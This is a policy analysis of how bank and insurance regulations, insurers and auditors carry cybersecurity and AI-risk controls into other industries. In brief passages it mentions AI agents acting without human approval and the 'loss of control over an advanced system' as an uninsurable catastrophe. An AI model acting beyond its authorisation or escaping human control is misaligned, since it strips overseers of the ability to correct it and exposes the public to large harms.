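The Safeguards Rule rests on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which lets the FTC set security standards only for "financial institutions". The law defines that phrase much more broadly than everyday usage does, to include mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. EDUCAUSE Review's *Policy Analysis* (2021) explains that colleges have to comply because they handle student financial aid. In 2021 the FTC added "finders", companies that bring buyers and sellers together to make their own deals. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some requirements, including the written risk assessment and the incident plan.

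A university must now put one named person in charge of protecting its student-aid records, partly because New York required the same of its banks, as the footnotes show. The requirement has therefore spread well beyond supervised banking. But the university had no choice about adopting it, and the rule covers only customer information, not research data.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, urged the FTC to cover every organisation that collects consumer data. The FTC replied that the statute did not allow it.

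The FTC has a separate power over unfair and deceptive practices, which covers most companies, and had been using it to demand similar controls. To show that its proposals were basic, it cited its own complaints against companies such as Uber, for storing sensitive personal information unencrypted, and the hotel group Wyndham, for failing to keep an inventory of the computers on its network. The Wyndham complaint dates from 2012, five years before Part 500, so a retailer that keeps such an inventory today may not have taken the practice from New York's bank regulator. Part 500 may itself have collected practices that security specialists already recommended to everyone.

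Two claims of voluntary spread come from interested parties. Debevoise & Plimpton's *The FTC's Strengthened Safeguards Rule* (2021) suggested that businesses outside the rule could use it as a guide, and that meeting it might help them argue in a dispute that their security was reasonable. The advice is sensible, but it does not show that any business followed it. A software trade association told the FTC that the older Safeguards Rule already influenced companies outside it, because financial firms bound them by contract or because they competed on security. The association was then arguing against wider coverage, so it had a reason to say that the rule was spreading well enough on its own.

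### New York's hospitals

Part 500 has also influenced rules outside finance. In October 2024 New York's Department of Health adopted cybersecurity rules for general hospitals (Ropes & Gray, *New York State Adopts Cybersecurity Program and Incident Reporting Requirements for Hospitals*, 2024). A requirement to report incidents within 72 hours of identifying them took effect immediately. A year later hospitals also had to have a security chief, annual penetration tests, multi-factor logins, staff training and an incident plan. Many of the definitions and requirements closely match Part 500, according to the law blog Healthcare Law Insights.

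In a notice reprinted in the New York State Dental Association's *NYSDOH Issues Revised Proposed Hospital Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024), the department explained why it kept a term borrowed from Part 500, "non-public information". Five commenters had asked about the term, which covers more than the health records that federal privacy law protects. The department kept it partly because sharing vocabulary with Part 500 would help the state respond to incidents.

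The 72-hour deadline is weaker evidence of copying. The department first proposed a two-hour deadline and extended it after ten commenters objected. It said it was aligning the deadline with industry standards, and the EU's GDPR also has a 72-hour deadline. The department also revised parts of the rule to fit NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and federal goals for health care, so Part 500 was one source among several.

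The department estimated running costs of $2 million a year for a large hospital. Its estimates for 191 hospitals, grouped by number of beds, total roughly $240 million to $260 million a year, although hospitals with mature security programmes were already paying much of that. The state set aside $650 million for hospital technology, partly to help hospitals comply.

By the time of the notice, banks and insurers in New York had been working under Part 500 for seven years. Its text was public, and hospitals could have hired the same consultants. Yet the department found "significant differences in preparedness statewide" and was responding to more than one hospital incident a month. Any voluntary copying by hospitals had not removed those differences.

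### Who borrowed SR 11-7?

SR 11-7 has a reputation for wide influence. The evidence varies a great deal with the group of firms in question.

Official documents show that the Federal Housing Finance Agency issued its own bulletin on model risk in 2013, covering much the same ground as SR 11-7, the bank guidance on model risk. The agency oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders. These companies are not banks, but they are central to the financial system and have a full-time financial regulator.

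**Foreign supervisors.** CRA writes that SR 11-7 triggered similar guidance around the world and became the "de facto template" for supervising model risk. CRA sells model-risk services and does not document the causal link. The official texts make the link plausible. Britain's definition of a model is nearly the same as the one in SR 11-7, and such similar wording is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared belief in testing models. Canada's definition is broader than the original and covers almost any algorithm that turns data into an output. In these examples, the rule spread to other countries but stayed within finance. Even in the United States, the FDIC took six years to adopt SR 11-7 for the banks it supervises.

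Fintech lenders had a commercial reason to follow SR 11-7, because a bank that bought a lending model had to validate it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that banks and their service providers "relied heavily" on the guidance in developing and deploying models. This is a law firm's general impression of its market, given without figures. For fintechs, it covers only the models they supplied to banks. A fintech that lent its own money had no bank customer, so it lacked this reason to follow the guidance.

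In 2023 the NAIC adopted a bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and 25 jurisdictions had adopted it by March 2026. The bulletin nearly matched the data-security law's total in just over two years, probably because a commissioner can usually issue a bulletin without waiting for a legislature. It expects insurers to test their AI systems and oversee vendors, as SR 11-7 expected of banks. But its connection to SR 11-7 is uncertain, because the commissioners wrote their own text and any careful regulator might ask for testing.

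The claim that other industries copied bank rules is weakest for hospitals and technology firms. People recommend bank-style model validation to both, but no survey appears to have counted how many follow SR 11-7 or why. The nearest thing to official support is that the Playbook for the NIST AI RMF, the general US framework for AI risk, lists SR 11-7 among its references. A software company that follows the Playbook may therefore adopt an idea from bank regulators without knowing it, but it could also skip that part because the Playbook is voluntary.

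### What happened when the original disappeared?

The banking agencies rescinded SR 11-7 in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of its replacement, SR 26-2. This tested what organizations outside banking had copied from SR 11-7.

Practitioners who had relied on SR 11-7's authority to justify validating generative AI lost it. Paul Merrison, who works for the software company Tetrate, had twice written about AI governance on the assumption that SR 11-7 covered generative AI. In *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), published on the blog of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, he told practitioners to stop citing it as the reason such systems need validation. He advised them to rely instead on consumer-protection law, rules on third-party risk, and commitments their own boards had already made. Merrison thought the engineering case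 for validation had not changed. But a validation team often needs a regulator's backing as well as a good argument to get its budget, and a US team working on a chatbot can no longer cite SR 11-7.

Firms also have to decide what counts as "the model", since a generative system may combine a purchased model, a prompt, a document search and a vendor's frequent updates. Merrison advises them to write their own definition into contracts and board reports. These definitions will probably differ between firms, which makes a common standard less likely.

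Supervisors that had written their own versions, such as Britain's and Canada's, were unaffected. Similarly, if New York repealed Part 500, hospitals and car dealers would have the same duties as before. Once another authority has enacted a copy, that copy stays in force even if the original is repealed. A company policy that merely cites the original still depends on it.

Public authorities did almost all of the documented copying. New York's financial regulator influenced the insurance commissioners, the FTC and the state's health department, and US bank guidance probably influenced British and Canadian supervisors. Organisations outside finance that adopted controls from Part 500 did so because a law or regulation required them. The evidence is somewhat biased towards public authorities, because agencies publish their reasons and companies do not. A manufacturer could have copied SR 11-7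 into its internal policies in 2015 without anyone outside noticing. Still, if voluntary copying had been common, a survey or court case should have revealed it by now, and the state of cybersecurity at New York's hospitals in 2024 also suggests that it was not.

### Lending that moved away from the banks

Strict bank rules can also push business towards firms that do not have to follow them. US mortgages are the best-studied example. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examined why shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. Fintech lenders, which handle applications online, grew especially fast.

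The study looked at four burdens that grew heavier for banks after the financial crisis:

- higher capital requirements, which limit how much a bank can lend for each dollar its shareholders have put in
- tougher treatment of mortgage servicing rights, the right to collect a borrower's payments for a fee
- lawsuits over earlier mortgages
- the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which moved savings institutions to the OCC

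Each burden fell more heavily on some banks, and so on some counties, than on others. The study used a difference-in-differences design, like the one Gao and colleagues applied to small listed companies, to compare the change in shadow banks' market share in harder-hit counties with the change elsewhere. Banks cut back where the new burdens were heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

The study then fitted a mathematical model of the mortgage market to the data to divide the overall growth between causes. Regulation accounted for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. An earlier draft had put the shares at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*. The two versions are close, but these estimates depend more on the model's assumptions than the county comparisons do. Fintech lenders also charged 0.14 to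 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, so borrowers seem to have been paying for convenience, and some would have switched whatever the banks' regulators did.

None of the four burdens was guidance on models or cybersecurity. Capital requirements affect the profit on every loan a bank keeps, while validating a credit model costs about the same however many loans the bank makes with it. The findings are therefore weak evidence that SR 11-7 drove lending out of banks. Even capital rules may matter less than they seem to, since Buchak, Matvos and colleagues later found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans, including central-bank bond purchases, affected lending far more than changes in capital requirements did.

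The study shows that a regulatory regime can keep the firms it covers while their business moves to firms it doesn't cover. Listed companies that stayed small to avoid Section 404 gave up growth, but in the mortgage market no firm had to shrink deliberately. Borrowers went to lenders that bank examiners don't supervise, so the examiners could no longer ask about the models that priced these borrowers' loans. An AI rule that slows banks' lending decisions could have the same effect.

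The lenders that gained still had to meet some financial standards. Chicago Booth notes that fintech lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so their loans had to meet those companies' terms. They are also subject to the Safeguards Rule, including the parts that originated in Part 500, because they fall under the FTC's jurisdiction.

The banks contributed to that. In the comments that led to the FTC's 2019 proposal, The Clearing House, an association owned by the largest commercial banks, asked for rules on large fintech companies that were closer to the banks' own. This resembles the lobbying that Bradford described. The lost business gave banks a reason to want their rules extended to competitors, but they had nothing to gain from a stricter rule for hospitals.

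## Do insurers spread compliance practices to other firms?

Unlike a bank, a hospital's insurer gains when the hospital improves its controls, because the insurer pays part of the cost when those controls fail. Insurers also sell to almost every industry, and many lenders and customers will not deal with an uninsured firm. An insurer could therefore bring bank-style AI controls to a manufacturer that no financial regulator supervises.

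An insurer that requires firms to adopt AI controls would be spreading financial compliance practices only if it had taken those controls from finance. It could instead base them on its own claims history or on a general catalogue of good practice.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Suppose the manufacturer applies for insurance against cyberattacks, and the insurer asks whether staff need a code as well as a password to log in from home. If they don't, the insurer can refuse cover, charge more, or require the code as a condition of the policy. It can also scan the firm's systems from outside, send an auditor, offer advice, or exclude certain losses from the policy. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count seven such methods, from pricing to the handling of claims.

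After an attack, the insurer checks whether the customer's answers on the application were true. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. Travelers said it learned after a ransomware attack that the firm, which had attested to using multi-factor logins, used them only to protect its firewall. The firm agreed to the cancellation. Checking answers only when a customer makes a claim costs the insurer little, and the prospect of a check gives customers a reason to answer honestly.

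Discounts are a weaker incentive than the risk of losing cover. Car insurers have often taken 20% off for an anti-theft transmitter. If a company pays $200,000 a year for AI cover, the same discount would save it $40,000. At $5,000 per system, that would pay for controls on eight AI systems. A company with hundreds of systems will not change how it runs them all to save that much. Losing the policy, and with it a customer who insists on cover, could cost far more.

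### The case for and against

Economists usually expect insurance to make people less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem they call moral hazard. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can reduce moral hazard and sometimes make customers safer. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer makes more money if accidents are prevented. It also sees many claims, so it can learn which precautions work. An insurer that finds a cheap, effective precaution can require it, lower its prices and win business.

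In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers turn vague legal duties, such as "due care", into specific instructions, such as installing sprinklers.

Electrical safety is a good precedent. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), no law required the laboratory's mark, but insurers and retailers came to expect it, and building codes later relied on it. Insurers created this de facto standard from their own engineering tests rather than from a regulator's rules.

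The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz named this view the "regulation thesis" but reject its stronger claims. They argue that most of what insurers do only limits damage that insurance itself causes. For example, a firm might have 10 accidents a year without insurance and 14 with it, because it grows careless. If the insurer's conditions bring the number down to 12, they prevent two accidents, but the firm is still less safe than it was without insurance.

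Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases on both sides. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But insurers that cover directors and officers against lawsuits often did little to limit corporate misconduct. They would have been well placed to spread Sarbanes-Oxley's controls, so their record is evidence against the idea that insurers spread whatever good governance practices exist.

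Which side is right in a given market depends largely on three conditions. The insurer needs loss data that show which precautions work, it must be able to tell careful customers from careless ones and charge them different prices, and it must not lose business to a rival that asks fewer questions. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to help, since customers should prefer an insurer whose requirements save them money. Critics point to insurers that underprice risk to gain market share, and a customer comparing two quotes may well choose the insurer with the shorter form.

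A firm can reduce its legal exposure without reducing harm, for example by not writing down what went wrong. A liability insurer may encourage this when it is cheaper than reducing the harm.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test, because it involves a fast-changing technology and controls that bank regulators also wanted. Its best-known success is multi-factor login, which nervous insurers made a mainstay in the 2010s, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

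Trout and colleagues agree that insurers now treat multi-factor logins as a minimum, but they date the change later. They say insurers competing for customers were too lax to insist on them until a surge of ransomware in 2020 and 2021 drove premiums up sharply and gave insurers the leverage to do so. Their timing fits the facts better, since the surge would probably have done less damage if most insured firms had already been using the logins.

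Use of multi-factor logins has risen since, but insurers were not the only cause. Staff began working from home in 2020, software companies started turning on the feature by default, and regulators such as the FTC began to require it. To isolate the insurers' effect, a study would have to compare insured firms with similar uninsured ones before and after the application forms changed.

Research on cyber insurers' behavior is more critical. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, Talesh calls them "symbolic regulators", and an earlier article by Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that new data tools had changed insurers' marketing and pricing but had little real effect on their conduct. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Daniel Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 experts about what happens after a breach. They found that insurers commonly appointed lawyers to direct the technical investigators, and that the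 lawyers often advised against writing a formal report because an opponent might obtain it in court. This may protect the victim from a lawsuit, but it also deprives the insurer of loss data.

Insurers have tried to fix this. Several large ones formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, in 2021, and many now scan applicants' systems in minutes instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. But their stake is still limited, as Trout and colleagues report that even a business with cyber insurance recovers only 28% of its losses in the average breach.

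#### Did the controls come from financial rules?

Finance asked for multi-factor logins before insurers did. US bank regulators told banks in 2005 that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk online transactions, and PCI DSS required a second factor for remote access from its first version. But insurers changed their approach after receiving ransomware claims from their own customers. Underwriters (the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price) also choose which controls to check using a list from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that advises organisations in any industry.

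The clearest direct link is in New York. In February 2021 its Department of Financial Services, which wrote Part 500, issued guidance to the insurers it supervises on selling cyber insurance. It advised them to ask customers about controls such as access restrictions, encryption and incident plans, and to reward good security through pricing. A bank and insurance regulator was therefore trying to influence security at hospitals and factories through their insurers. However, the guidance let insurers set their own requirements, and ransomware losses were already pushing them to ask customers for better security.

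Insurers probably influenced regulators too. When New York amended Part 500 in November 2023, it added requirements for firms to keep protected backups and for the largest firms to use software that detects intrusions on individual computers. Cyber insurers had been asking about both since the ransomware surge.

### AI exclusions

General liability policies cover businesses against lawsuits, such as a customer suing over an injury or a rival suing over a copied advertisement. Until recently, most did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to Trout and colleagues, it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

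Insurers whose policies may cover AI losses without mentioning AI have usually not asked about AI controls or charged for the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents.

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding generative AI, written by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts common policy wording. Insurers including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial filed their own versions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. That is a small share of the millions of US businesses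 with liability cover, even if the count missed many. But Lucas (2026), writing in November in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, described the exclusions as spreading, including to policies that cover professional mistakes.

The standard definition covers any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". If a bakery's chatbot writes a slogan that copies a competitor's, an insurer with this exclusion could refuse the claim. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if a person rewrites half of the slogan first. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

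Exclusions do little to spread AI controls. An insurer that will not pay for AI losses has no reason to ask how a bakery tests its chatbot, and a careful bakery pays the same premium as a careless one. The exclusion may make some firms more cautious, since they now bear the loss themselves, but it gives them no guidance on which controls to adopt.

### AI policies and the certificates behind them

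Insurers can demand controls only if they explicitly sell cover for AI. A few do, either as an addition to another policy, often with a low limit, or as a separate policy that pays up to $50 million for losses from problems such as false statements by a chatbot, leaked data or copied material. Start-ups in this market include Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI. The commentary's author works for AIUC, as do Trout and two other contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

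In a Geneva Association survey, over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The Geneva Association is an insurance industry think tank. The record of voluntary audits under Section 404(b) is a reason to give these answers less weight until firms have paid for the cover.

Trout and colleagues, who include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, set out what an underwriter should ask an applicant:

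- whether customers or only staff use the system, and how open-ended its task is
- whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight there is
- who manages AI risk, what they know and what powers they have
- what records the firm keeps of tests before release and of incidents afterwards
- how it limits an agent's access, and whether it can return to an earlier version

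A bank examiner would recognise most of the insurance paper's questions. The OCC's framework also ranks AI uses by their authority to act and the human oversight they receive, and the question about powers resembles SR 11-7's requirement that validators have influence. But the paper appeared in July 2026, four months before the OCC's framework, so the framework cannot be the source of its questions. Both probably stem from the same worry about agents that act without approval.

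The paper recommends outside testing as well, because customers often answer questionnaires wrongly. Certificates can supply some of the evidence. Trout and colleagues compare four standards that an underwriter might use, and their treatment of false statements by an AI system shows how far apart the standards are:

| Standard | Issuer | Can a firm be certified? | Treatment of false statements by AI |
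|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Yes | No mention; the firm defines its own checks |
| NIST AI RMF | US government | No | Recommends technical safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | Yes | A general check on invalid output |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Yes | Prescribes safeguards and requires a pass in outside tests |

AIUC revises its standard and repeats the tests every quarter. This is the closest AI equivalent of the early Underwriters Laboratories, except that a single start-up with an interest in selling insurance maintains the standard. The paper discloses this interest and applies the same criteria to all four. Certification by outside auditors raises separate issues, but an insurer values it for the test results, which it can use to set premiums.

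None of the four comes from a financial regulator. No insurer appears to have publicly tied AI cover to SR 26-2, the OCC's framework or the FS AI RMF, but many application forms are private, and one written for banks could well mention them. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to align with NIST's framework because they expect US courts to consult a free government document when deciding what reasonable care required. NIST's Playbook refers to SR 11-7, so some bank practice could reach other firms that way, but in a very diluted form.

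### Why extreme losses are hard to insure

Insurance works when losses are mostly independent. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss, expects ten losses a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover them in all but one or two years in a thousand.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and that the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits them all at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but a bad year costs $10 billion. The insurer needs fifty times as much money in reserve, and has to charge customers for holding it. The real market is similar enough to be a concern, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of business use. Some insurers may exclude failures of the underlying model for this reason, although proving that the model caused a loss takes detailed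 logs.

The size of potential losses is another obstacle. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most $20 billion of commercial cover across all its policies. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for losses above about $50 billion, the range in which they place disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of control over an advanced system. Standard policies also exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so most of the economy has no cover for an AI catastrophe today.

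The lack of past losses is perhaps a smaller difficulty. Early insurers of nuclear plants estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report of the time put the rate at one per 20,000. But reactors changed slowly, while the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months.

Proposals for frontier AI developers borrow heavily from the nuclear power industry. Trout and colleagues describe how the US Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an accident: ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, plant operators together pay about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators also set up a body to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) that charged safer plants lower premiums.

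Trout wants lawmakers to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a similar mutual. Trout argues that the market already punishes companies for routine product failures, but a developer racing its rivals has too little reason to prepare for a rare disaster. Trout also argues that overconfident founders buy too little insurance. The proposal would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. A mutual of a few rivals would have expertise and a strong common interest in avoiding an accident, but those companies would write and enforce their own safety rules.

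Such a requirement needs liability law behind it, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Legal scholars raised this objection in comments on a California state report that had treated insurance as useful by itself (Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). California's frontier AI law of 2025 does not focus on who pays for harm, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

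*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for losses no private insurer could cover, charging developers premiums that reflect their risk. Governments tend to pay after a disaster anyway, and a premium would at least charge the developer beforehand. How well this works depends largely on the price. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a backstop that brought them back to the market. Trout and colleagues call the backstop a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard.

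## Do auditors and consultants spread them?

Few companies have AI insurance, but many already pay an accounting firm to check their accounts or advise on their systems, and the same firms work for banks. An accountant who tests a bank's model inventory may later work with a hospital group. The firm has good reason to use the same checklist there, since it has already paid to write it and train the staff. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure.

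Sarbanes-Oxley is the best test of whether accountants carry methods from one client to another. From 2004, large numbers of them had to learn quickly how to test listed companies' internal controls under Section 404. If accountants do carry methods over, they should then have started using the new ones on their charity and private company clients.

### What happened to the auditors' other clients

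Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland (2019), in *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets*, studied both groups. For private companies, they used a banking association's records of about two million financial statements that borrowers gave their banks between 1995 and 2011. Accountants had attested to just over half of these. Some were full audits, some lighter reviews, and some compilations, in which an accountant helps prepare the statements but gives no assurance that they are right.

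Between 2003 and 2005 the attested share fell by 6.3 percentage points, or 12% of its level before the Act. Borrowers instead gave their banks tax returns or accounts they had prepared themselves. The share had been unusually high before the fall, probably because some auditors had just left the listed-company market and had time for other clients. Over 2004–2009 as a whole, it was 2.2% below its long-term trend, and by 2010 it had recovered. Full audits held steady, perhaps because lenders' contracts required them, while compilations fell by 8.4%. Savich reported in 2006 that some banks were asking borrowers for stronger controls, but banks in general were getting fewer statements that any accountant had looked at.

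Nonprofits could not drop their audits so easily. Any nonprofit that spent at least $500,000 of federal grants in a year needed one, and its tax return disclosed the fee. The study followed 8,123 nonprofits from 2000 to 2009 with another difference-in-differences design. It compared those whose auditors had begun giving Section 404 opinions to listed clients with those whose auditors gave none. Of the 138 auditors that did both kinds of work, 57 began giving these opinions in 2004 and the rest later, so nonprofits were exposed in different years. Before that exposure, fees in the two groups had moved in parallel.

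After an auditor took on Section 404 work, its nonprofit clients' fees rose by an extra 5.4%, or about $2,200 on a $40,000 audit. This was twice the increase that other nonprofits faced. The likelihood that a nonprofit would change auditors also more than doubled.

The rise in fees fits a shortage of accountants much better than it fits more thorough audits, which would be good evidence of spread. Most American companies close their books in December, so accountants are busiest in the first months of the year. Duguay and colleagues found that fees rose more for nonprofits with December year-ends than for other nonprofits, and that this gap had disappeared by 2009, as newly trained accountants joined the firms. But nonprofits with other year-ends also paid somewhat more, so more thorough audits may explain part of the rise.

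The shortage ended, but the audit market did not return to how it was before. Based on the pattern in 2000, the study predicted that auditors with more than 100 listed clients would have 16.4% of the nonprofit market by 2013, but they had 6.1%. More than 1,500 nonprofits left the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), according to Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*. Even firms that kept both listed and nonprofit clients increasingly served them from separate offices.

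One reason is that the PCAOB, which regulates auditors under the Act, set standards only for audits of listed companies. Auditors with more than 100 listed clients were inspected every year, and a typical inspection lasted five months, compared with four days for smaller auditors. Audit partners also told the researchers that nonprofits paid lower hourly rates. According to Andrew Sutherland, one of the three researchers, the growing complexity of the rules pushed many auditors to specialise in one market (MIT Sloan, 2017). This did give nonprofits more choice, as the number of auditors with at least five nonprofit clients rose from 54 to 68.

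### Did the methods travel anyway?

Duguay and colleagues show that the accountants who knew Section 404 methods best were moving away from unregulated clients. The study does not show directly that those methods stayed inside listed companies, because it measured fees, auditors and types of statement, not whether charities began separating duties or testing their payment approvals.

Auditors could still have spread the practices in some ways. Staff may have left large firms for small ones and taken their training with them. Some nonprofits also kept a large auditor of public companies, and partners said a few of these cases were favours to board members who were also executives of listed companies. Ostrower found that charities with corporate directors were more likely to have most of the practices associated with the Act. When a charity has both a corporate director and such an auditor,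 it is hard to tell which of them introduced a practice.

Feng and Elder (2017), as summarised by Duguay and colleagues, come closest to measuring practices. Among nonprofits, moving from a Big Four auditor to a smaller one was associated with later internal control weaknesses. Those that moved may have lost a good influence, but they may also have already been in trouble, or their new auditors may have reported weaknesses the old ones had let pass.

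The labour shortage affects only some of what an accounting firm sells. A firm can give the same model policy to its hundredth client as cheaply as to its second, but it needs trained people to test whether engineers follow the policy. When regulated clients need those people urgently, other clients pay more or go without. A sudden new AI rule for banks could therefore make it harder, for a few years, for a manufacturer to find someone to test its AI.

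### Reports and certificates for AI

Accountants have had one real success in carrying control reports into new industries, the SOC 2 report. In it, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's security controls and, if the company chooses, on matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over a period of months.

SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. Under an older standard called SAS 70, accountants examined and reported on outside processors, such as payroll companies, whose mistakes could distort a client's accounts. Section 404 made listed companies ask for many more of these reports. Technology suppliers then began showing SAS 70 reports to customers as general proof of security, although the reports were never designed for that. In 2011 the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, introduced SOC 2 to meet the demand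 for such proof. The report format spread far beyond listed companies, but accountants had to rewrite its content for the new purpose.

SOC 2 covers the controls around an AI system better than the system itself. An auditor can check who has access to a chatbot's records and whether somebody approved the last software change, but the criteria do not set a level of accuracy for the chatbot's answers. Companies usually share the reports with customers in confidence, so there is no public register to count them from.

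ISO/IEC 42001, a standard specific to AI, was published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission for companies in any industry. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies audit companies against it. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA, a policy research centre. CEPA notes that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

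The certificate covers only what the company put forward. AWS's November 2024 certification, for example, covered four named AI services. The company also declares which of the standard's 38 listed controls apply to it, and although it must justify any exclusions, the certificate does not show them. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) examined what a customer can check from public evidence. It reports that certification bodies sold certificates for about nineteen months before the standard governing certifiers came out in July 2025. It also reports that the main international register does not let anyone list a certifier's clients, so a customer needs the certificate number to search it. Tesseract sells audits of certification claims, so it gains from doubts about them, but these points are easy to verify.

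Fewer than 400 firms worldwide held a certificate in October 2026, according to Aventra, a Malaysian technology supplier that was announcing its own. Its press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), gave no source, and the company had a reason to prefer a low number. The annual ISO Survey, which first covered the standard in its 2025 edition, is a better source for an exact count. The older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, had 96,709 certificates in the previous edition, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). Even if the true number of AI certificates were ten times Aventra's figure, it would be about 4% of that. ISO 9001, for quality management, has 1.6 million, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026).

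Many more companies say the standard influences them. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 36% of respondents said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their responsible-AI practices, 33% named the NIST AI RMF and 60% named the EU's GDPR. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. At most a tiny fraction of the companies that cite the ISO standard are certified to it, so most presumably use it as a reference. Fewer companies seem to commit publicly to a framework. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* summarises a 2025 report in which 13% of companies said they aligned their strategy with a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those that cited a framework named the EU AI Act.

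GDPR, the AI Act and the ISO and NIST texts all apply across industries, and no financial regulator wrote any of them. The best-known certificate holders are companies that sell AI or advice about it, and they get certified mainly to reassure customers. Aventra says its certificate lets clients skip vendor reviews that take months. A furniture maker that uses AI to plan deliveries does not have this reason to get certified.

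### The accountants' guidance on generative AI

Accountants have more influence over AI that affects a company's accounts. In February 2026 COSO, the body whose voluntary framework became the standard for Section 404, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, which adapts the five components and 17 principles of its 2013 framework. It sorts uses of generative AI into eight types and suggests minimum controls and measurements for them. The types include data extraction, reconciling transactions and carrying out tasks autonomously, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*.

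Suppose a listed furniture company lets an AI system read suppliers' invoices and match them to orders. If the system misreads 7,000 as 1,000, the accounts will be wrong. The accounting firm EisnerAmper advises companies to treat such outputs as claims that need checking. A clerk might compare 50 invoices a month with the originals and record the errors, much as a bank back-tests a credit model. Management must then cover this control in its yearly Section 404 assessment, and at a larger company the auditor must assess it too.

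COSO's guidance is therefore the most plausible case of a financial regime bringing AI controls to ordinary companies. It builds on an existing legal duty, auditors already know the framework, and the companies covered are in many industries. But the regime is securities law, not bank supervision, and the duty covers only AI that can affect the accounts, which excludes, for example, a company's AI for screening job applicants. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes the guidance as applicable to all entities. Any entity may use it, but private companies have no Section 404 assessment to pass.

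The profession has a stake in this framework. The AICPA is one of COSO's five supporting organisations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*. Three Deloitte employees wrote COSO's 2021 AI paper, according to TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, while academics helped write the 2026 guidance.

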